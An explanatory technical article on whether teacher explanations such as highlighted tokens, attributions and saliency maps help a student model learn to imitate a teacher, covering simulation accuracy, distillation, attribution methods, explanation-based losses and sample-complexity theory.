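# Explanations as training supervision: do highlighted features help a student model learn a teacher's behaviour?

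## The setup with a teacher, a student and explanations

A common way to train a machine-learning model, the student, is to have it imitate another model, the teacher. The training data usually contain only inputs and the teacher's answers. Some researchers add an explanation of each answer, most often by highlighting the parts of the input that mattered. For example, if the teacher labels a film review negative, the explanation might highlight the words "poorly acted". The student later has to classify new reviews without highlights. The question is whether it will predict the teacher's labels for them better than a student trained on the same reviews and labels without the highlights.

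Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turned that question into a measurement. The teacher is a function $f_T$ that gives an output for every input $x$. (It may also be a person, as may the student.) The experimenter runs the teacher on $n$ inputs and collects the plain dataset

$$\hat{D} = \{(x_1, \hat{y}_1), \dots, (x_n, \hat{y}_n)\}, \qquad \hat{y}_i = f_T(x_i).$$

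The explanation-augmented dataset has the same inputs and outputs, plus an explanation $e_T(x_i)$ for each:

$$\hat{E} = \{(x_1, e_T(x_1), \hat{y}_1), \dots, (x_n, e_T(x_n), \hat{y}_n)\}.$$

For a film review, $e_T(x_i)$ is a row with a one or a zero for each token (a word or a piece of a word). This row is called a highlight. Many explanation methods instead give every token a score, called an attribution, and experimenters convert these scores into a highlight by keeping the top-scoring share of tokens, for example the top 10%. Neither dataset contains the gold label, which is the correct answer according to whoever built the original data. If the teacher misreads a sarcastic review, the student is trained on the teacher's wrong label.

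The experimenter then trains the same student twice, once on each dataset, and tests both versions on inputs that neither has met. Simulation accuracy is the share of those inputs on which student and teacher give the same output:

$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big].$$

The gain is the difference that the explanations make:

$$\text{gain} = A(f_{S,\hat{E}}, f_T) - A(f_{S,\hat{D}}, f_T).$$

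If the student trained without explanations agrees with the teacher on 900 of 1,000 new reviews and the student trained with them agrees on 920, the gain is two percentage points.

That number depends on the whole setup. A different student, a different way of feeding in the explanations (the next section describes several) or a larger $n$ can change it, so Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several students and dataset sizes. The student also needs room to improve, because one that already copies the teacher almost perfectly from outputs alone cannot gain much, however good the explanations are. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), which builds on the same framework, describes a constrained student, which may have less capacity than the teacher or only part of the teacher's data.

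### Why the explanations stop at training

Both students predict from the input alone. One practical reason is that computing the teacher's explanation for a new review requires running the teacher on that review, which also gives the teacher's prediction.

The other reason is that explanations at test time can reveal the teacher's answer. Suppose a teacher highlights the first word of every review it calls negative and the second word of every review it calls positive. A student that receives these highlights at test time can predict the teacher's label without having learned anything about reviews (a later section discusses this problem, called leakage). In training, the same highlights add almost nothing, because the dataset already includes the teacher's labels. However, an explanation that listed all the teacher's weights would still let a student of the same architecture copy the teacher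 exactly. Pruthi and colleagues prevent this by allowing only explanations that people can read and by testing students whose architecture differs from the teacher's.

Other studies use similar terms for different experiments. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) computes the gain by the same kind of subtraction, but also adds the explanation to the student's input at test time. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, show a language model the explanation of one answer and, without training it, ask it to predict the explained model's answer to another question about the same passage. A five-point gain in one of these designs can't be used to predict the results of the others.

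### Ordinary distillation

Training on a teacher's outputs is older than the interest in explanations. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique the name distillation and a form that is still standard. Their student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible answer, wrong ones included. An image model may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot, and the ratio carries information about how the teacher generalises. Because such small numbers hardly affect the loss, Hinton and colleagues soften them. If the network's raw score for class $i$ is $z_i$, the softened probability is

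$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)},$$

where a higher temperature $\tau$ spreads probability over more classes. The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to $\tau = 1$ for use. When gold labels exist, a second, smaller term in the loss rewards the student for predicting them.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the large teacher made 67 test errors. A smaller network trained on gold labels without regularisation made 146, but the same network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft probabilities. In another run, the student's training data contained no 3s. The student still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly, but only after one parameter, the bias for that class, was adjusted to suit the test set.

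So a teacher's probabilities can convey a lot without an explanation. In the framework of Pruthi and colleagues, the student gets the teacher's top answer, $\hat{y}_i$, but not its full probabilities. Even if highlights improve on training with top answers alone, they might not help a student that already has the full probabilities.

### Copying the teacher, being right, and ranking explanations

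An experimenter may want a student that copies the teacher, errors included, perhaps to study the teacher through it. Another possible aim is a student that scores well on gold labels, in which case the teacher's errors are a nuisance. The student may also serve only to rank explanation methods by how well they teach. Studies mix these aims, and a result for one often does not hold for another.

Even in simple cases, a student can score higher than its teacher against gold labels and still be a mediocre copy of it. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distilled a classifier of IMDb film reviews into a student of the same architecture. The teacher was right on 79.4% of test reviews and the student on 80.4%, yet the two agreed on only 86.5%. With two possible labels, exactly one model is right whenever they differ, so the student must have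 corrected the teacher on about 7.3% of reviews and gone wrong where the teacher was right on about 6.3%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise reports only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation in language models between agreement with the teacher and the student's performance.

High agreement with the teacher can also mislead, because two accurate models agree with each other even if neither has learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues note that models with 75% and 95% accuracy must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if they trained separately. The sentiment teacher of Pruthi and colleagues is 93.5% accurate, so a student that got every gold label right but had learned nothing about this teacher would reach a simulation accuracy of 93.5%. Highlights that only teach the student what negative reviews sound like will therefore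 produce a gain, so the gain mixes knowledge of the task with knowledge of the teacher. Stanton and colleagues separate the two in distillation by training a second student on an independent teacher and checking whether it agrees with the first teacher just as often.

The teacher's errors are the most informative cases for judging whether a student has learned its behaviour. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) measure agreement separately on inputs the teacher gets right and wrong, then subtract the agreement that control models reach. In one experiment on small photographs, distillation raised agreement on the teacher's errors by about 12 percentage points, far more than on its correct answers. Some of this difference is expected because independent models already agree on most of what the teacher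 gets right, which leaves less room for improvement. But the highest gold-label accuracy in that experiment, 65.7% against 64.4% for the best distilled student, came from a control in which a uniform distribution replaced the teacher's probabilities. Higher gold-label accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a student has learned anything specific to the teacher.

A student can copy some of its teacher's errors and still benefit from distillation overall. In particle physics, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) finds that distillation removes many more of the student's mistakes than it adds.

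When the goal is to rank explanation methods, a fair comparison matters more than the size of the gain. Every method is tested with the same student, the same data and highlights of equal length, so that none passes on more marks than another. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) applies this approach to translation models. A ranking does not show whether the best method is better than no explanation at all, so the experimenter still needs a student trained without explanations for comparison.

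### Where the highlights come from

People can highlight text by hand, but most of the experiments compute highlights from the teacher. Eight methods recur.

Several explanation methods start from the gradient, which measures how fast the teacher's output would change if the vector that represents a token moved slightly. Gradient norm scores each token by the length of its gradient, so it measures how sensitive the output is to the token but not whether the token raises or lowers it. Gradient × input takes the dot product of the gradient and the token's vector, which gives a signed score. Both methods describe the teacher's behaviour only for small changes to the input.

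Integrated gradients covers more ground. It starts from a baseline $x'$ that stands for an empty input, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and accumulates gradients on the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to the difference between the teacher's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Layer conductance extends this idea by measuring how much of that difference flows through each unit of a chosen layer. Pruthi and colleagues use the first encoder layer and aggregate the result for each token. DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, but it passes the difference in output back through the network layer by layer and gives each unit a share. This lets it assign credit where the gradient is zero or jumps.

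LIME doesn't need access to the teacher's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance with words missing, records the teacher's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. It uses this model's weights as the scores.

Attention weights are the source of explanations that requires the least extra computation, because a network with an attention mechanism already uses them to set how much each token contributes when it combines information across the text. But they may not measure each token's influence on the output. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that naively averaging the weights over the network's parallel attention heads has proved unreliable.

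Grad-CAM is an explanation method for image models. It takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, sums the weighted maps, and keeps only the positive part. The result is a coarse heat map of the image regions that support the class.

### How much the methods disagree

Pruthi and colleagues used each of the seven text methods to select the top 10% of tokens in film reviews, then counted how many tokens each pair of methods had in common. The table shows this overlap as a percentage.

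| | Gradient × input | LIME | DeepLIFT | Layer conductance | Integrated gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 27 | 13 | 22 | 19 | 22 | 30 |
| Gradient × input | | 11 | 28 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| LIME | | | 11 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| DeepLIFT | | | | 18 | 23 | 25 |
| Layer conductance | | | | | 49 | 22 |
| Integrated gradients | | | | | | 24 |

Random highlights overlap with any method's highlights by 10%. The 21 pairs of methods overlap by about 21% on average. Twenty of them fall between 11% and 30%, and the other, at 49%, is a pair of methods that share most of their mathematics. In a review of 200 tokens, two methods would each mark 20 and typically have about four in common, compared with two by chance. LIME's overlap with every other method is barely above chance.

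This does not prove that most of the methods are wrong, because a hostile review may contain thirty damning words, and two sound methods could highlight different ones. But measures that compare the order of the features also show disagreement. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named the phenomenon, and 84% of the data scientists interviewed for it had run into the problem at work. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite the 2022 paper's median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction as below 0.5, where 1 means identical order. *Position* (2026), a paper on models of DNA sequences, also finds low agreement among five methods, including DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LIME, across three models.

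Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to unstated choices in the methods, such as what counts as an absent feature or which baseline to start from. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines another possible cause, the methods' bias towards certain positions in a text or certain tokens, and tests for it on artificial strings of full stops and commas, which have no meaning to highlight. The choice of method therefore changes the student's training data. If LIME highlights don't help the student, that is weak evidence about attention highlights, because they would have marked mostly different words.

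## How an explanation enters the student's training

A student that learns from the teacher's answers alone minimises a single loss, which is small when its predictions match those answers. To use highlights as well, most experimenters add a second loss and minimise the sum. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the general form as

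$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how much the explanation counts. The highlights appear only in the second term, so the finished student needs nothing but the input.

Five versions of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ recur in the literature. In all of them, the explanations stay fixed while the student trains (a later section covers explainers that learn to help the student). Much of what researchers know about how these losses fail comes from work without a teacher model. That work uses human rationales (words or pixels that people mark as justifying a gold label) to improve a model's score on the gold labels.

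### Attention regularisation

Attention regularisation pushes the student's attention towards the highlighted tokens. A typical student is BERT, a transformer language model from 2018. BERT adds a special classification token to every text and predicts the label from that token's final vector. In each layer, this token has an attention weight for every token in the text, and these weights are positive and sum to one. Pruthi and colleagues take the weights from the last layer and average them over the attention heads, which gives a distribution $\alpha_{\text{student}}$ over the tokens. They turn the highlight into a second distribution, $\alpha_{\text{exp}}$, which is uniform over the highlighted tokens and has a tiny constant value elsewhere. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

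$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_{\text{exp}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{student}}) = \sum_j \alpha_{\text{exp},j} \ln \frac{\alpha_{\text{exp},j}}{\alpha_{\text{student},j}}.$$

It is zero when the distributions match. (Pruthi and colleagues print this term with a minus sign, but in a loss that training minimises, a minus sign would push attention away from the highlight.)

Take a text of five tokens, "a poorly acted crime film", with "poorly" and "acted" highlighted. The target is 0.5 on each of these two and, ignoring the tiny constant, zero on the rest. If the student spreads its attention evenly, every token gets 0.2 and the penalty is

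$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} = \ln 2.5 \approx 0.92.$$

If training raises the attention on each highlighted token to 0.4, the penalty falls to $\ln 1.25 \approx 0.22$, however the remaining 0.2 is spread over the other three tokens. The penalty does depend on how attention is split between the two highlighted tokens. A student with 0.79 on "poorly" and 0.01 on "acted" also has a total of 0.8 on the highlight, but its penalty is 1.73, almost twice that of uniform attention.

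The loss gives all highlighted tokens equal weight, even if the teacher's attribution gave them very different scores. Pruthi and colleagues also tried giving the student the teacher's whole attention vector instead of the top 10% of tokens. With 500 training examples, this raised simulation accuracy by a further 0.9 percentage points, but with 2,000 the difference was only 0.1 points.

The choice of distance varies. Ferreira and colleagues use the mean absolute difference between the two distributions, and Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, use binary cross-entropy between the attention weights and the row of ones and zeros. Every version requires a student with attention weights. A plain BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, has none, so Pruthi and colleagues could not train theirs this way. (Some experiments write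 attributions directly into the student's attention instead of adding a loss, but they do this at test time too, and a later section covers them.)

Attention regularisation acts directly on the part of the network that feeds the classifier, so bad highlights can make the student much less accurate. As a control, Pruthi and colleagues used a variant of the leaking highlights from the previous section, which marked the first 10% of tokens for a positive label and the next 10% for a negative one. With 1,000 reviews, a BERT student trained on these highlights reached a simulation accuracy of 82.8%, compared with 91.5% without any highlights. The loss had trained the student to attend to positions that depend on the label, and the label is not available at test time.

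The student can also fail in a subtler way, by reducing the loss without changing which words it uses. By the last layer, the vector at each position mixes information from the whole text. The student's final attention can therefore focus on "poorly acted" while the vectors at those two positions carry information from other words.

Ferreira and colleagues tested for this with a sentiment classifier and human rationales. They measured how well an attribution agrees with a rationale by AUC, the probability that a random highlighted token scores higher than a random unhighlighted one, expressed as a percentage (50 is chance). Training raised the agreement of last-layer attention from 35.6 to 78.6. They also used DecompX and ALTI, two attribution methods that follow contributions through all the layers. Agreement slipped from 58.5 to 58.4 with DecompX and rose only from 59.0 to 64.5 with ALTI.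 By these two measures, the classifier's reliance on the highlighted words hardly changed.

The student's scores on reviews from other sources still improved slightly. On one collection of film reviews, the average F1 score (a classification measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) rose from 91.0 to 93.1, partly because fewer training runs turned out badly. A gain from attention regularisation is therefore weak evidence that the student relies on the highlighted words.

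Ferreira and colleagues extended the effect deeper into the model by applying the loss to attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, and requiring the explanation loss to stay low throughout training. DecompX agreement then rose to 76.9, but F1 on the original test set fell from 94.4 to 91.1. With last-layer attention, the same requirement barely changed DecompX agreement or F1.

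The benefit also varies by task and model. Kamp and colleagues trained four small language models on 14 tasks with human rationales. Attention regularisation raised F1, averaged over three runs, on six tasks for BERT, six for GPT-Neo, seven for Pythia and eight for ModernBERT. BERT improved most at detecting arguments on topics absent from its training data, where its F1 rose by 14% in relative terms, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

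Kamp and colleagues offer two reasons why a highlight might not help. The model may already rely on similar words, or the highlight may draw it away from a shortcut that happens to work on the test data. The second problem also arises when a student imitates a teacher that relies on a shortcut. A person's highlight will lead the student away from the teacher, whereas an accurate attribution would mark the shortcut.

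### Multitask learning

In multitask learning the student predicts the highlight as well as the teacher's answer. A shared encoder, such as BERT, turns the text into one vector per token. A classifier on top predicts the answer, and a sequence labeller predicts for each token whether it belongs to the highlight. The loss in Pruthi and colleagues is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i; \theta) + \log p(e_i \mid x_i; \phi, \theta)\Big],$$

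where $\hat{y}_i$ is the teacher's answer, $e_i$ is the highlight, $\theta$ includes the encoder's weights and $\phi$ belongs to the labeller alone. Their labeller is a linear-chain conditional random field. It scores the whole row of ones and zeros together, so that a mark on one token can make a mark on the next more likely.

The explanation can affect the classifier only through the shared encoder. For the labeller to predict that "poorly acted" belongs to the highlight, the encoder has to represent those words differently from "crime film". The same representation is meant to make the label easier to predict. The student only needs to produce a vector for every token, so a plain BiLSTM is enough. Language models that learn from written explanations often use the same arrangement, with a loss on the explanation's text in place of the labeller (a later section describes them).

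But nothing in the loss forces the classifier to use what the labeller has learned. The encoder may hold information about the highlight in one part of each vector while the classifier uses another part. Kamp and colleagues suggest this as one reason multitask learning did worse than attention regularisation in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues. Their other suggestion is that the labeller may learn too little from the highlights.

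The results on small datasets fit the second reason. When BERT learned from 600 film reviews that people had labelled and highlighted, it reached 75.5% without the highlights, 75.2% with multitask learning and 81.5% with attention regularisation. With 1,200 reviews, the figures were 81.1%, 82.5% and 84.0%. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that multitask learning needs more examples before it helps.

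The balance between the two terms could also cause trouble, because the formula weights them equally but the second sums over every token. In a review of 200 tokens with 20 highlighted, a labeller that gives each token a 10% chance of being highlighted has a loss of about 65, while a classifier that gives each of two labels a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. Unless the experimenter rescales the terms, the labelling task can dominate the encoder's early training.

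However, the weak link between the tasks offers some protection against harmful highlights. The highlights that lowered the BERT student's score by almost nine points under attention regularisation made little difference in multitask learning with 4,000 reviews. The student scored 93.4% with them and 93.6% without them.

### Attention alignment for question answering

In question answering, an explanation can link phrases in the question to the corresponding phrases in the passage. For the question "who plays mabel's voice on gravity falls", the explanation might link "mabel" to "Mabel Pines" in a passage about an actress, and "gravity falls" to "Gravity Falls". A plain highlight would mark all of these words without showing which ones correspond.

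Pruthi and colleagues keep the pairs with a loss of their own. Let the explanation $e$ contain $|e|$ pairs, each with a question phrase $\phi_k$ and a passage phrase $\pi_k$. (Here $\phi_k$ is a phrase, not a set of weights.) The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = -\log\left(\frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{k=1}^{|e|}\alpha_{\text{student}}[\phi_k \to \pi_k]\right),$$

where $\alpha_{\text{student}}[\phi_k \to \pi_k]$ is the last-layer attention from the question phrase to the passage phrase, averaged over the tokens of the question phrase and over the heads. If this attention is 0.1 for one pair and 0.3 for the other, the mean is 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. Raising the mean to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.69.

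The student needs attention layers that process question and passage together, and the teacher has to supply linked phrases, which few explanation methods produce. Such links can help the student considerably. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT on 500 questions for which people had provided answers and links, and scored its answers by their word overlap with the people's answers. The score was 28.9 without explanations, 31.2 when attention regularisation used the linked words as a plain highlight, and 37.3 with the alignment loss.

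Because the formula takes the logarithm after averaging, a student can lower the loss while ignoring one of the pairs. Attention of 0.8 on one pair and zero on the other gives a loss of 0.92, while attention of 0.3 on both gives 1.20. The KL penalty for plain highlights, by contrast, rises when the student neglects any one highlighted token. The alignment loss also acts only on the last layer. Ferreira and colleagues did not test question answering, but a student could satisfy this loss in the same superficial way as their sentiment classifier did.

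### Penalties on input gradients

The losses so far act on attention weights or on a side task. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead restrict how the model's output responds to its input. Their annotation marks what should not matter. For input $n$ and feature $d$, $A_{nd} = 1$ if the feature is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. If $p_{nk}$ is the model's probability for class $k$ and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss is

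$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log p_{nk}\right)^{2} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

The loss used by Ross and colleagues has three terms. The "right answers" term is the ordinary classification loss. The "right reasons" term is large when a small change in an irrelevant feature would change the log-probabilities. The "regular" term keeps the weights small.

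They considered the opposite approach, making the gradients of relevant features large. But a relevant feature can properly have a small gradient when the input is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be, whereas an irrelevant feature's gradient should be zero.

A model with two classes and no hidden layers shows what the penalty does. Its probability for the first class is $p = \sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The derivative inside the brackets is then $w_d(1 - 2p)$, so an irrelevant feature adds $w_d^2(1-2p)^2$ to the penalty. At $p = 0.9$ this is $0.64\,w_d^2$. Training can reduce it by shrinking the weight $w_d$, as intended, or by moving $p$ towards 0.5, where the model favours neither class. The first term of the loss discourages moving $p$ towards 0.5, but only while $\lambda_1$ is moderate. When Ross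 and colleagues raised $\lambda_1$ too far, their network did no better than random guessing.

Ross and colleagues ran their main experiment on Decoy MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten-digit dataset with a misleading clue added. Each image has a 4 × 4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training set, the square's shade depends on the digit, from white for 0 to nearly black for 9. In the test set, the shade is random. A network with two small hidden layers reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST. On Decoy MNIST, the same network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set but 55% on the test set. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary MNIST.

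Ross and colleagues got a similar result on a small tabular dataset. They put measurements of iris flowers next to measurements of tumours, so that either set could predict the label. Test accuracy was 92% but fell to 81% when they removed the iris features from the test data. With a penalty on the iris features, the network did about equally well with and without them.

They also built images of 5 × 5 coloured pixels in which either of two rules separates the classes. In one class, the four corners have the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. A network trained on labels alone always learned the corner rule. Penalising the network for relying on the corners made it learn the other rule. Annotating 50 images, about 0.2% of the data, was enough if every training batch included annotated examples.

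On the same images, an annotation could reduce or increase the amount of training data the network needed. With a penalty on every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. A penalty on the corners alone lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three different colours can occur in 24 arrangements, and four matching corners in only four.

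Choosing $\lambda_1$ is difficult because validation data usually contain the same misleading clue as the training data, and so favour a model that exploits it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are of similar size, and report that being off by a factor of ten does little harm. When nobody can mark the irrelevant features, they train a network, mark the features with its largest gradients as irrelevant, and train again. On Decoy MNIST, retraining once in this way restored the ordinary accuracy.

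The method works with any differentiable student, with or without attention, but each update is slower and uses more memory because it requires a second derivative. The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input, and training has to differentiate that again with respect to the weights.

The penalty also constrains the gradient only at the training inputs. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) illustrate the consequence with points in a plane whose vertical coordinate is irrelevant. The trained boundary was almost exactly vertical near every training point, so the penalty was close to zero, but the boundary curved between the points and the prediction still depended on the irrelevant coordinate. A strong penalty on the size of the weights straightened the boundary. Heo and colleagues also prove for one class of regression models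 that zero gradients at the training points ensure insensitivity elsewhere only if the model is very smooth, which can worsen its fit.

They then made Decoy MNIST harder by placing a whole decoy image beside each digit and randomly swapping the two sides. Ordinary training reached 15.1% accuracy. The gradient penalty raised this to 72.5%, but accuracy on the worst digit class was only 46.2%. The penalty had reduced the network's sensitivity to the digit as well as the decoy, so the gradients on the decoy were tiny in absolute terms but still about a quarter as large as those on the digit.

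Heo and colleagues obtained much better results by adding a loss on altered images. During training, they searched for the change to the irrelevant pixels that most increased the classification loss, then trained the network to classify the changed image correctly. With both losses, accuracy was 96.9% overall and 95.8% on the worst class, much higher than with either loss alone.

In a test on skin lesions, half the harmless images contained a coloured patch, which ordinary networks use as a clue that a lesion is harmless. The gradient penalty, which discourages the network from relying on the patch, raised accuracy on harmless images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered it on cancerous images from 79.6% to 63.2%.

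When a student imitates a teacher, the penalty needs a list of features the teacher ignores. The tokens outside a highlight are a poor substitute. If the highlight keeps the top 10% of tokens, the teacher may still use many of the other 90%, and a student with zero gradient on all of them would be a worse copy. Ferreira and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained their sentiment classifier to match gradient × input scores to human rationales. In ordinary training, the scores' AUC rose only from 50.7 to 53.8. When they forced the explanation loss down, AUC rose to 81.5, but F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.6 on the original test set and from 91.0 to 75.8 on the other film reviews, with large differences between runs.

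### Matching saliency maps

If teacher and student are both networks, the experimenter can apply the same explanation method to both and train the student until the two explanations agree. This is common for images, where the explanation is a heat map (saliency map). *XD-RCDepth* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to train a small network that estimates distances using a car's camera and radar. The teacher has 62 million parameters and the student about 9 million.

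They compute Grad-CAM maps at three layers of each network. Distance estimation has no class score, so they take gradients of the mean predicted distance. With $F_{l,c}$ for channel $c$ of the feature maps at layer $l$ and $w_{l,c}$ for its average gradient, the map is

$$M_l = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_c w_{l,c}\,F_{l,c}\Big).$$

They flatten each map into a vector and divide it by its length, which gives $a_l^S$ for the student and $a_l^T$ for the teacher. The loss averages one minus the cosine of the angle between the two over the set $K$ of chosen layers:

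$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{l \in K}\big(1 - \langle a_l^S, a_l^T\rangle\big).$$

If the teacher's four-cell map were $(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$ and the student's were $(0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)$, their cosine would be 0.96 and the loss 0.04. If the student's map had nonzero values only in the last two cells, the loss would be 1. Training changes only the student, so the teacher's maps stay fixed.

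*Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients* (Hernandez, Chang and Nordling, 2025) matches maps by squared distance instead. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is exactly twice the cosine loss, as the example confirms ($0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$), so halving the weight on the loss makes the two equivalent. The maps differ more, because the paper's maps come from the activations of a middle layer and contain no gradients. A Grad-CAM map is computed from gradients, so full training through the student's map requires second derivatives, unless one treats the channel weights $w_{l,c}$ as constants.

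The student doesn't need attention layers, but its feature maps must have the same height and width as the teacher's, or the experimenter has to resize one of them. The number of channels can differ because the attention map sums over them. This makes the method easier to use across architectures than older forms of distillation that match every channel.

Dividing by the length discards the overall strength of the response, so the loss compares only how brightness is distributed across the maps. The loss also gives no training signal if the student's weighted sum is negative everywhere, because taking the maximum with zero then sets the whole map to zero, and small changes to the student leave it at zero.

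Sun and colleagues combine the loss with two others. They give a weight of 1.0 to the error against distances measured by laser, 0.5 to the map loss and 0.5 to a loss that compares the teacher's and student's predictions after sorting distances into bins. The average error, for distances up to 80 metres, was 2.232 metres without distillation, 2.114 with the map loss alone, 2.132 with the bin loss alone and 2.054 with both. So the maps added something to what the teacher's predictions already provided. But these are errors against measured distances, not a measure of agreement with the teacher. Nor did the ablation include random or shuffled maps, which would show whether the content of the maps was responsible. (A later section covers similar experiments on image classifiers.)

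Hernandez and colleagues also use the teacher's integrated gradients without adding a loss term. They compute the maps once before training and blend them in equal parts with some of the training images. This avoids computing second derivatives and puts no condition on the student's architecture. They leave the other images unaltered so that the student also learns to classify images without maps, which is what it will be given after training.

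### Requirements and constraints compared

| Loss | Attention layers needed | Second derivatives needed | What the loss acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention regularisation | Yes | No | Attention weights, usually in the last layer |
| Multitask learning | No | No | A side task that shares the encoder |
| Attention alignment | Yes, across question and passage | No | Attention between linked phrases |
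| Input-gradient penalty | No | Yes | The output's response to small input changes |
| Saliency-map matching | No, but spatial feature maps | With Grad-CAM, unless channel weights are held constant | Maps at the chosen layers |

Only multitask learning places no constraint on how the student gets from input to answer. The two attention losses and map matching constrain intermediate quantities, and a student can often satisfy them while computing its answer much as before. The gradient penalty comes closest to constraining the answer itself, though only near the training inputs. A tighter constraint makes the explanation more likely to change what the student relies on, but it also makes errors in the explanation more harmful. This is a concern when the highlights come from attribution methods that disagree as much as those in the previous section. A loose constraint may work well if the experimenter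 only wants a higher score, as last-layer attention did for Ferreira and colleagues' sentiment classifier. To claim that the student has learned which features the teacher uses, the experimenter must also check the trained student with an attribution method not used in training.

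## Theory of why extra information in training can help

Suppose a teacher calls a review negative whenever it contains at least one of 10 particular words from a vocabulary of 1,000. The student knows that the rule has this form but not which words are on the list. There are

$$\binom{1000}{10} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{23}$$

possible lists, so picking out the right one takes $\log_2(2.6 \times 10^{23}) \approx 78$ bits of information. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. No student can be sure of finding the list from fewer than 78 labels, however cleverly someone chooses the reviews, and it will usually need more, because a label that the student could have predicted carries less than one bit.

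If the highlights mark every listed word in a review and nothing else, and each review contains two of the ten words at random, the student will have seen all ten highlighted after about 14 reviews on average.

The saving is smaller for a student that already knows something about the task. A pretrained language model might begin with a shortlist of 50 damning words. Choosing 10 of those takes about 33 bits, so 34 labels might be enough. The student can also score well without the full list, since missing a rare word affects few reviews.

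Numerical explanations can reduce the number of examples needed even further. A linear teacher, $f_T(x) = w \cdot x$, with $d$ features has $d$ weights that the student must learn. Each output value gives the student one equation in those weights, so the student needs $d$ linearly independent examples to solve for them. The gradient of $f_T$ with respect to $x$ is $w$ at every input, so one exact gradient gives the student all the weights. For a linear model of MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, the student needs either one gradient or 784 output values. This assumes that the student knows the teacher is linear and receives exact numbers.

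### Gradients of networks

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended the linear argument to networks with one hidden layer:

$$f_T(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0).$$

Each of the $h$ hidden units is active on one side of a flat boundary and outputs zero on the other. The network is linear between boundaries, so its gradient is constant there. If a short step crosses the boundary of unit $i$, the gradient changes by $\pm w_i A_i$, which gives that unit's parameters up to a sign. The algorithm moves along a random line, uses binary search to locate all $h$ gradient changes, and then recovers the signs by solving $2h$ linear equations.

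With high probability, this takes on the order of $h \log h$ queries, each of which returns an output or a gradient. Learning from output values alone requires on the order of $dh$ queries. The proof assumes exact gradients and linearly independent vectors $A_i$ (so there can be no more hidden units than input dimensions). The algorithm also chooses its own inputs, whereas a student normally learns from a fixed collection of texts or images.

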